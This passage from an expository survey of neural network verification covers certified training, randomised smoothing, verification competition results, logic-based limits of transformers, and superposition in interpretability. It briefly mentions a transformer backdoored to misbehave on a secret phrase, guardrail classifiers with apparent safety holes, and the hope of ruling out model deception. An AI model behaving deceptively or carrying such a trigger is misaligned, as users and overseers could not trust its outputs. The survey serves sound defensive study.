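Such a rewriting is not always available. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman, Martin Vechev and others have proved theorems about what interval analysis can and cannot certify, and one limit is simple enough to derive here. Consider any network with one input x and one hidden layer. As x grows, each hidden unit's contribution to the output either never falls or never rises. Call the total of the rising contributions R(x) and the total of the falling ones F(x). Between l and u, intervals combine the highest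 value of R, which occurs at u, with the highest value of F, which occurs at l. For the lower limit they do the opposite. The width of the computed range is

[R(u) − R(l)] + [F(l) − F(u)].

The width of the computed range is at least the total amount that the output rises and falls as x moves from l to u. For example, 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x moves from 0 to 2. The total is 2, so the computed range is at least 2 wide whatever weights training produces, while the true range is only 1 wide.

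A second hidden layer removes the error in this case. The network

y = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x))

computes the same function for x between 0 and 2. Intervals place the inner expression between −1 and 1, and the outer ReLU cuts this to 0 to 1, which is exact. But for x between 0.5 and 1.5 they still give 0 to 1, although the output never falls below 0.5. An architecture that gives exact intervals on one region may thus give loose ones on another.

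### Training for verifiability

Since the same function can be easy or hard to verify, developers can train a network so that its bounds are tight. Standard training adjusts the weights to improve the scores for each training image. Training with interval bounds instead uses the worst scores that the intervals allow for a box of images around each training image, taking the lower limit for the right label and the upper limit for every other label. Gradient descent then favours weights that give the right answer even with these scores.

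The method restricts the network severely because it penalises loose bounds even where the network is robust. Newer methods therefore combine the interval loss with the loss on adversarial examples found by an attack. Kaulen trained six image classifiers for the 2026 competition with one of these methods, MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report the results of checking each classifier on 10,000 test images using α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved local robustness. The changes apply to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

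| Images | Largest change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

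Networks trained only for accuracy have long exceeded 95 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. Networks trained for robustness to changes of 2/255, which are nearly invisible, are at least ten percentage points less accurate, and about a third of the images still have no proof of robustness. Accuracy drops below 60 per cent when networks are trained for robustness to changes of 8/255.

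The timeouts make the certified figures hard to compare. For changes of 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the normal one's, but the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61 per cent and the normal one 72.62. The results therefore show which network α,β-CROWN could verify more often, not which is more robust. The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks took about 35 days of computing. Kaulen regards verification time as a growing obstacle to progress in certified training, since a more robust network is of little practical value if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time.

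### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing classifier f without analysing f's weights. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on the copies and returns the most frequent label.

Suppose f would label a proportion p of all noisy copies "cat", and p is more than half. Then g also answers "cat" for every changed image whose distance from the original is less than

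σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The proof looks for the classifier most sensitive to the change:

1. Moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount and leaves its shape unchanged.
2. Many classifiers would label a proportion p of the original cloud "cat". By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the one that loses the most "cat" answers has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement.
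3. For that classifier, the boundary lies at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. Until the image has moved that far, more than half of the copies still get the label "cat".

No step depends on how f works, so the method applies to networks of any size and architecture. But p has to be estimated by sampling. If f labels all 100,000 noisy copies "cat", one can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is above 0.99993, which gives a guaranteed distance of about 3.8σ. Doubling the distance at the same σ would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ copies. More noise also increases the distance, but it makes the images harder to recognise, which reduces accuracy.

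The guarantee covers every image within the distance, but there is a small probability that the sample was misleading. The guarantee applies to g, not to f, so users have to run the network many times for each answer.

Euclidean distances are not directly comparable with limits on each pixel. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the image moves a distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. With σ = 0.25, smoothing guarantees the classification only within a distance of about 0.95, even if the network classifies 100,000 noisy copies identically. Intervals are a better fit for limits on each pixel than smoothing, which suits limits on the overall distance.

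### The verification competition

Published results are hard to compare because research groups test their tools with different networks, computers and time limits. The VNN-COMP competition grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020. Kaulen and colleagues note that the 2021 edition introduced standard file formats and hardware. Participants and outside researchers propose benchmarks, each a set of networks, specifications and time limits. The time limits within a benchmark normally total at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and teams must finalise their tools' settings before the final test queries become public.

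The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive proportionally fewer, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,000. Since 2024, benchmarks that get votes from at least half of the participating teams have entered the regular track, and the rest have gone into the extended track. This arrangement favours benchmarks that many tools can already handle.

The 2025 edition had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Some of the networks, with sizes from Kaulen and colleagues, were:

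| Benchmark | Purpose | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| CORA | Classifying small images | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| TLL | Artificial networks for testing | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
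| cGAN | Generating road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Several of the largest networks have very few inputs. In cGAN, for example, the network turns a distance and four other numbers into an image of a road with a vehicle ahead, and then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier only has to search a five-dimensional region, however many weights the network has.

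Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 queries in the regular track with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600, or the full 1,600 under a second rule that allowed for tiny rounding differences in counterexamples. The 2026 results, which the organisers presented in Lisbon in July, covered 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks.

| Tool | 2025 score, out of 1,600 | 2026 score, out of 2,400 |
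|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |

The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a new verifier that Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, optimised slopes and branch and bound. It solved 3,108 queries, only 56 fewer than the winner.

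In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the regular queries (3,164 of 3,373), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But almost a third of the queries came from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. It solved 38 of the 60 queries from Kaulen's six image classifiers, which he had selected to include many difficult cases. The total was higher than in 2025, but the increase doesn't measure progress because the set of benchmarks changed. The organisers want to introduce benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

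The baseline without splitting, SuperSimple, found 1,007 counterexamples, or 85 per cent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27 per cent as many. Part of the gap may be because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has results for only 17 of the 24 benchmarks. The figures still fit the way the methods work, since an attack needs to find just one bad input while a proof has to cover the whole region.

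The best tool varies from query to query. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that leading verifiers strongly complement each other. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN performed about equally well on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other did not. Someone who needs a proof for one network may therefore do better to run several tools than to rely on the top-ranked one.

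A network's size is also a poor indicator of how much a proof covers. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the competition, and its queries range from changes to all 150,528 input values to changes to a single pixel of one photograph. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, has networks of up to 7.4 million parameters that recognise objects indoors, and its queries concern camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof that no movement this small changes the label is a worst-case guarantee, but a robot's camera would leave the region it covers almost immediately.

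## Transformers and the reach of logic (2020 to 2026)

Most networks that researchers have verified are ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs. Language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017 that uses an operation called attention to process sequences of varying length. Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU, but it is closely related to the threshold units of McCulloch and Pitts.

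### How attention works

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, its embedding. An attention head updates these vectors with information from other tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, it computes a score for every token j,

sⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d,

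where d is the length of the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)),

and the head's output is the weighted average a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A layer usually has several heads, followed by a small ordinary network that processes each token separately.

### Why attention is hard to bound

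A ReLU has one input and two linear pieces, so a verifier can split it into two linear cases. An attention score multiplies numbers from the query by numbers from the key, and both can change with the input. The graph of such a product is a curved saddle, so no finite number of cases makes it linear.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) describes an early verifier that encloses each product between two planes. If q lies between q₋ and q₊, and k between k₋ and k₊, two upper planes are available:

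- U₁ = k₊q + q₋k − q₋k₊
- U₂ = k₋q + q₊k − q₊k₋.

For q and k between −1 and 1, the product qk has the upper bounds U₁ = 1 + q − k and U₂ = 1 − q + k. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, U₁ is 3 and U₂ is −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is still −1, but the values of U₁ and U₂ are swapped.

The 2020 verifier always used U₁. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) noted that the smaller of the two planes equals U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂). This let them replace the ReLU with a line, as linear bounds do for ReLU networks, and use an optimiser to choose its slope. Both planes still give 1 at q = k = 0, where the product is 0. A score in GPT-2, a 2019 language model, is the sum of 64 such products, so their errors also add up.

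*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that the softmax, despite its exponentials and division, is not what makes verifying attention hard. If the values are fixed and each score can vary independently within an interval, one can find the worst case by sorting the tokens by value and trying every cutoff, raising the scores of the tokens above it as far as possible and lowering the rest. If the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within boxes, a fast algorithm finds the exact worst case for one head.

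But if the query and a key can each vary within a box, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens, because their score can encode a hard problem about dividing a graph in two. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always approximate the answer to within 1/200 of the head's output range, even if the score between the two tokens varies by no more than 2.

Verifiers lose further precision when they bound the attention weights and the values separately. Suppose one token has score t and value 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1, and another has score 0 and value 0. The first token's weight is at most 0.73, at t = 1, and its value is at most 1, at t = 0. Multiplying these maxima gives an upper bound of 0.73 on the output, but the true maximum is 0.5, at t = 0.

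Ataei's method tracks weights and values together. On every attention head of the smallest GPT-2 model, it gave tighter bounds than linear methods, typically by a factor of four to twenty. These bounds apply to one head at a time, for small changes to its input vectors, so they do not guarantee anything about GPT-2's answers.

### The return of threshold logic

An attention head can take a majority vote. If all scores are equal, every weight is 1/n and the output is the average of the values. If the letter b has value 1 and the letter a has value 0, the head outputs the share of b's in the text, and the next part of the network only has to check whether this is at least one half. A threshold unit with n inputs of weight 1 and threshold n/2 computes the same function.

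Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, proved a general theorem of this kind. It covers transformers that classify a text of n tokens and compute with numbers whose length in bits grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. For every such transformer, there is a sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers that gives the same answer on every text, whatever its length. Ordinary first-order logic can state that something holds for some position or for all positions. The majority quantifier, M, adds "for at least half of the positions". For example, the sentence

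(M i: a at i) and (M j: b at j) and no b comes before an a

accepts exactly the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. It accepts aaaabbbb, but it rejects aaabbbbb, where fewer than half of the letters are a's, and baaaabbb, which starts with a b.

If a transformer stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, an attention weight of 1/n rounds to zero once the text length n is large enough, so a head cannot average over the whole text. David Chiang and colleagues had already found a logic that covers fixed-precision transformers, but it cannot express the example above, a's followed by equally many b's, which transformers can learn in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that a common 16-bit format allows uniform attention over about 100 million tokens, but an 8-bit format over only about 2,000.

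An earlier paper by the same authors had placed these transformers within TC⁰, the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in the input length. This is plausible because a transformer also has a fixed number of layers, and threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide in a fixed number of steps. The majority quantifiers are essential because, according to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), plain first-order logic covers transformers with hard attention, in which only the highest-scoring tokens get any weight, but not those with ordinary soft attention.

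Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every log-precision transformer has an equivalent logical sentence, but they believe that many sentences have no equivalent transformer. Their theorem is therefore most useful for showing what transformers cannot do. For instance, no log-precision transformer can compute the permanent (the number of ways to choose a 1 from each row so that no two are in the same column) of every matrix of zeros and ones.

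### What chain of thought adds

The theorem covers a single pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their proof fails if the transformer can generate tokens that become part of its input at the next step. Language models do this in chain of thought, when they write out intermediate steps before answering. A single pass has the same number of layers however long the text is, but each generated token adds another pass that can use the results of earlier ones.

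Complexity theorists suspect, but have not proved, that no family of TC⁰ circuits can take a list of rearrangements of five cups and give the cups' final order for lists of every length. A transformer that writes down the current order after each rearrangement needs only that order and the next rearrangement to continue. A transformer can simulate any finite automaton in the same way, by writing down the state after each symbol.

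Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, cite proofs that encoder–decoder transformers, which process an input and then generate text token by token, are Turing-complete. The proofs apply to idealised models with no limit on how much text they can generate. This text works like the external tape that McCulloch and Pitts said would give their nets the power of a Turing machine.

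### Theorems about all transformers

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem holds for a transformer with random weights, a well-trained one, and one trained to misbehave when it encounters a secret phrase. Each has an equivalent logical sentence, but the theorem does not identify the sentence or guarantee that a person could understand it.

Suppose two transformers are meant to recognise strings of a's followed by equally many b's, and both classify a set of test strings correctly. One may have learned to compare the numbers of a's and b's, while the other may only check that no b comes before an a, if the test set contains no string such as aabbb that would expose the error. Both rules are easy to express in the logic, so finding out which one a transformer learned requires more tests or a study of its weights. A few researchers have managed such a study for a tiny transformer that picks the largest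 of K numbers.

A proof that no transformer in a class can perform a task shows that any trained model in that class must fail on some text, but perhaps only on texts far longer than anyone will use. Real models take only texts up to some maximum length, and any yes-or-no function on finitely many texts can be written as a formula, if only by listing the texts that get a yes. Merrill and Sabharwal's result is stronger because a single logical sentence works for texts of every length.

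They suggest that translating trained transformers into their logic could help with interpretation, because each part of a logical sentence states a condition on the text, whereas the parts of a transformer exchange vectors with no fixed meaning. They present this as speculation, and the theorem does not guarantee that the translation of a large model would be short.

### Whether any input produces a given output

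Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied a basic verification question: is there any text that a given transformer accepts? They used encoder-only transformers, which accept or reject a text in a single pass. Many safety questions have this form. For example, suppose a filter must reject every message in which a keyword is not followed by a permitted value. Verifying the filter means checking whether it accepts any message that breaks this rule.

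The problem is undecidable for some kinds of transformer, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The proof uses a puzzle with coloured tiles:

1. The tiles form a triangle with one tile in the top row, two in the next, and so on. Rules specify which tiles may be neighbours and which tiles must come first and last. The number of rows is free.
2. No algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether a valid triangle exists, because the rows can record the successive steps of a Turing machine.
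3. Writing the rows one after another turns a triangle into a text.
4. For any set of rules, one can build a four-layer transformer that accepts exactly the texts that describe valid triangles. Its heads compare each tile with the one before it, the one after it, and the one below it. For the nth row, the tile below is n positions further along the text.
5. An algorithm that could decide whether such a transformer ever answers yes would therefore solve the puzzle.

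Sälzer and colleagues obtained different results under different restrictions:

| Transformers | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, exact numbers | Any length | Undecidable |
| Hard attention, logarithmic precision | Any length | Undecidable |
| Any computable kind that includes those in the first row | At most n tokens | Decidable; NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed precision, repeating position codes | Any length | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
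| Fixed precision, arbitrary position codes | Any length | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. Computer scientists have proved that NEXPTIME-hard problems have no fast algorithm, but they only believe this about NP-complete problems. The problem in the third row is NP-complete if n is written as n strokes. If n is written in binary, a short query can allow very long texts, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

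Fixed precision makes the problem decidable because the network can then represent only finitely many numbers. In a very long accepted text, one can always cut out some stretch without changing the answer. If the transformer accepts any text, it therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, so a search only has to check texts up to that length.

Computers use fixed precision and models have a maximum text length, so the question is decidable for every deployed model. This helps little in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens to check. The theorems also allow sound verifiers that sometimes return "unknown". The undecidability proofs rely on hard attention, and whether the results hold with softmax is an open question.

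### Proofs about trained transformers

Verified transformers are much smaller than language models. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) could cite only two earlier lines of work on verifying transformers, both on sentiment classification. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) developed tighter softmax bounds that certified more cases in handwritten digit and sentiment classification, but it relied on existing methods to bound the products in self-attention.

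Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested their adjustable planes on ten sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, using 140 verification tasks per classifier. In each task, they let one word's vector change and looked for the largest distance within which they could prove that the label stays the same. This distance was about the same as with the 2020 method for one layer, but up to 3.6 times as large for six. This showed that the old bounds had become very loose in deeper networks, though the true distance may be larger than the new method could prove.

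The transformers in the VNN-COMP benchmark of 2025 classify images. They divide each photograph into square patches and treat the patches as tokens. Kaulen and colleagues describe two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.78% | 62.21% |

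The task is to prove, within 100 seconds, that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel value alters the label. The designers chose 100 images for each network after removing those where an attack succeeded or simple linear bounds were enough for a proof. A tool's success rate on this benchmark therefore does not show how robust the networks are on ordinary images.

The designers also altered the architecture to make verification easier. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which divides each token's vector by a measure of its spread, so the divisor changes with the input. These networks instead use batch normalisation, whose divisor is fixed after training. Liu and colleagues likewise left the division out of normalisation in their standard models. Proofs about such networks do not apply to transformers with layer normalisation, even those of the same size.

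### Boxes of embeddings and sets of sentences

Changing a pixel by 1/255 gives another image, but a small change to a word's vector usually doesn't give another word, so researchers need a different way to define the set of inputs for text. The safeNLP benchmark shows one approach. It uses an existing language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each sentence into a vector, which it reduces to 30 numbers. A classifier with 128 hidden units and about 4,000 parameters then gives a yes-or-no answer. One version is for recognising when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other is for medical safety.

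To build a specification, the designers took a sentence that the classifier should answer yes to and generated variants with the same meaning, using misspellings, word changes and paraphrases from another language model. They embedded all the variants and drew the smallest box that contained the embeddings. The verifier has to prove that the classifier answers yes everywhere in the box. Each of the 1,080 queries has a 20-second limit.

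*NLP Verification* (2024), which describes the approach behind the benchmark, calls the mismatch between boxes and sentences the embedding gap. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions and two paraphrases had the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (1, 0). This point may belong to a sentence with a different meaning, for which yes is the wrong answer, or to no sentence at all. A third paraphrase that nobody generated might have the vector (1.2, 0.5), outside the box. A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners, most of them probably far from any paraphrase.

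A proof for the box guarantees that the small classifier answers yes for every sentence whose embedding falls inside it. But checking whether a new sentence falls inside requires computing its embedding, and running the classifier on that embedding gives the answer directly. A guarantee about all paraphrases would also have to cover Sentence-BERT, which produces the embeddings, and would need a definition of "paraphrase".

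Word lists avoid the gap because every input in the set is a real sentence. If each of ten words has five permitted alternatives, there are almost ten million sentences. Ataei showed how to find the exact worst case for a single attention head by scoring each pair of candidate words, without trying every sentence. This method does not extend to a full transformer, where later layers receive vectors that already mix information from many words.

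Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, used boxes to analyze guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified only the last step, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the final hidden vector's entries and compares it with a threshold. They drew boxes around the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts. Because the last step is so simple, the lowest score in a box is easy to compute exactly. In every setup they tried, at least one box contained points that the classifier would let through, and they concluded that all three classifiers have safety holes.

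This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose four harmful texts have the vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the classifier flags a text if x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 is positive. It flags all four, but the smallest box around them also contains (−2, −1), which it does not flag because the sum there is −0.5. This failure may come entirely from the shape of the box. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn a failing point back into text, so the result does not show that any harmful prompt gets through. The boxes can also miss harmful texts. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained only 23 per cent of the vectors from held-out harmful texts.

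### Bounds for a single prompt

In recent work on full-size language models, researchers fix one prompt and bound the probability that the model's reply is acceptable, instead of proving a property for a set of prompts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of a harmful reply. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats text generation as a Markov chain, a random process that moves from state to state, so that users can check properties written in a formal logic.

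*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the probability that a language model's reply to a prompt is acceptable, and was tested on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. BEAVER builds a tree of partial replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and an automatic checker tests each finished reply. If the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 0.5 and the unacceptable ones 0.2, the remaining 0.3 belongs to replies that are unfinished or unchecked. The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.5 and 0.8. If the developer requires at least 0.9, the model has already failed the requirement on that prompt.

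These bounds are certain, unlike estimates from sampled replies. In tests on leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method, with fewer runs of the model. But no program can decide in general whether code is secure, so Wadhwa and colleagues used checkers from existing benchmarks, and any mistakes those checkers make affect the bounds.

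A certificate of this kind covers all replies to one prompt, so the developer has to run the calculation again if even one word of the prompt changes. Wadhwa and colleagues also sampled prompts from a collection of adversarial instructions and found, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 42 per cent of the collection was risky for every model and task. That result is statistical and applies only to prompts from the same source.

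## Features that share dimensions (2022 to 2026)

The guarantees computed for full-size language models cover one prompt at a time. Some interpretability researchers hope to support much broader claims by listing everything that a network represents. If the list were complete and contained nothing that could serve to deceive a user, one could argue that the network would not deceive anyone, whatever the prompt. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) compared such a list to a universal quantifier, the "for all" of logic, over the basic units of the network's computation. Their experiments also showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which makes the list hard to compile.

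### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a floppy ear in an image or the language of a text. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If features 1 and 2 have directions W₁ and W₂ and are active with strengths x₁ and x₂, they contribute

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂

to the layer's activation vector. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lands near the vector for "queen". There is also a theoretical reason to expect directions. Every unit starts by computing a weighted sum, so the next layer can read a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

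The term "feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat plus car. The second, any property that people understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts how proteins fold might use a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. They settled on the third, properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated unit for, and admitted that this is slightly circular. It is therefore unclear which properties a statement about "all features" covers.

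The directions don't have to line up with individual units. Two units can store one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Each unit then takes part in both features, as in the distributed representations of the 1980s, but the next layer can read either feature without error because the directions are perpendicular. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Large networks can store many features this way because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

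### The toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial ones. The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

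The columns of W are the feature directions, and the same matrix, transposed, reads them out. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Without the ReLU, the best solution keeps the m most important features and drops the others.

With the ReLU, the solution depends on sparsity. When trained on inputs without sparsity, a network with five features and two dimensions gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

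If only feature i is active, with strength 1, the readout for another feature j receives Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ. When this number is negative, the ReLU replaces it with 0, so the interference causes no error. Errors come mostly from inputs with several active features, and sparse features are rarely active together. Superposition also helps more when the features are similar in importance, as *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes.

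Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets by

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular shape:

| Arrangement | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 1/2 |
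| Pentagon | 2/5 |

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that features in such networks must settle into regular arrangements if the network uses its full capacity. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these arrangements are partly a peculiarity of the toy model, but they expected superposition itself to occur in real networks. Their evidence for this was indirect. For example, units in later layers of an image classifier respond to unrelated things more often than units in early layers do, and later layers detect rarer features.

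Networks can also calculate with features in superposition. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two ReLUs, but a network with 40 hidden units learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 sparse features.

### Three features in two dimensions

The triangle is small enough to check by hand. Take three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

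The product of any two of them is −½. With no bias, the readout ReLU(WᵀWx) gives

x₁′ = ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃),

and the same formula with the indices exchanged for the other two features. If every feature is either on (1) or off (0), there are four kinds of input:

| Active features | Stored vector | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | w₁ | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | w₁ + w₂ = −w₃ | (½, ½, 0) |
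| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, but when two features are active, it recovers each at half strength. A more powerful readout could correct this, because no other on-off combination produces the vector −w₃. But no readout can distinguish three active features from none, because both cases are stored as the same vector.

Training on average error nevertheless favours this code. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others. The squared error is 0.5 when two features are on and 3 when all three are, which gives an average of

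3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess p for the third, with an average error of p(1 − p). The triangle has a lower error whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.05, its error is 0.004, compared with 0.048 for the alternative. At this value of p, all three features are on in only one input out of 8,000, so a test on a few hundred typical inputs would probably not include that case.

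Suppose the specification requires an alarm when all three features are on and no alarm when none are. If the later layers receive only the stored vector, they must give the same output in both cases, so the network violates the specification whatever weights those layers have. A code like this can work very well on typical inputs, but it cannot provide a worst-case guarantee over all combinations of features.

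The same is true of every linear code with more features than dimensions, if the features can take any strength between 0 and 1. Some change to the feature strengths always leaves the stored vector unchanged. In the triangle, feature 1 at full strength with the other two at half strength gives the same vector as feature 1 alone at half strength.

A narrower guarantee is possible if at most one feature is active at a time, because the triangle then loses nothing. Some features do exclude each other, and Elhage and colleagues found that training tends to place such features in opposite directions, where sharing a dimension does the least harm. But a proof would need a precondition about which features can occur together. Nobody can write that precondition for a real network without a list of its features, and an attacker would look for inputs that violate it.

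Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their toy networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension. An attacker can change many unimportant features slightly so that their interference adds up on an important one, much as small pixel changes add up in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. Training the networks against attacks reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80 per cent as large as the input. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that superposition causes adversarial examples in real networks, since other theories also explain them.

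### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues proposed two main ways of dealing with superposition: train networks that don't use it, or find the feature directions in an ordinary network afterwards. Most researchers tried the second, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector a as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc) and â = W_dec f + b_dec.

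The entries of f are called latents. There are usually many more of them than entries in a, but σ makes most of them 0 for any given input. The columns of W_dec are the candidate feature directions. Training minimises

|a − â|² + λP(f),

where P penalises vectors f with many or large entries. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Researchers then look at the texts on which a latent is active and try to name it.

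Many latents do get clear names, including some for individual chemical elements. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether the latents are the network's true units, meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of the smallest GPT-2 model.

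To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what the smaller SAE already contained. Others improved it because they added information the smaller SAE had missed entirely. They saw such improvements at each increase in size they examined, so they found no sign that the list of features was complete.

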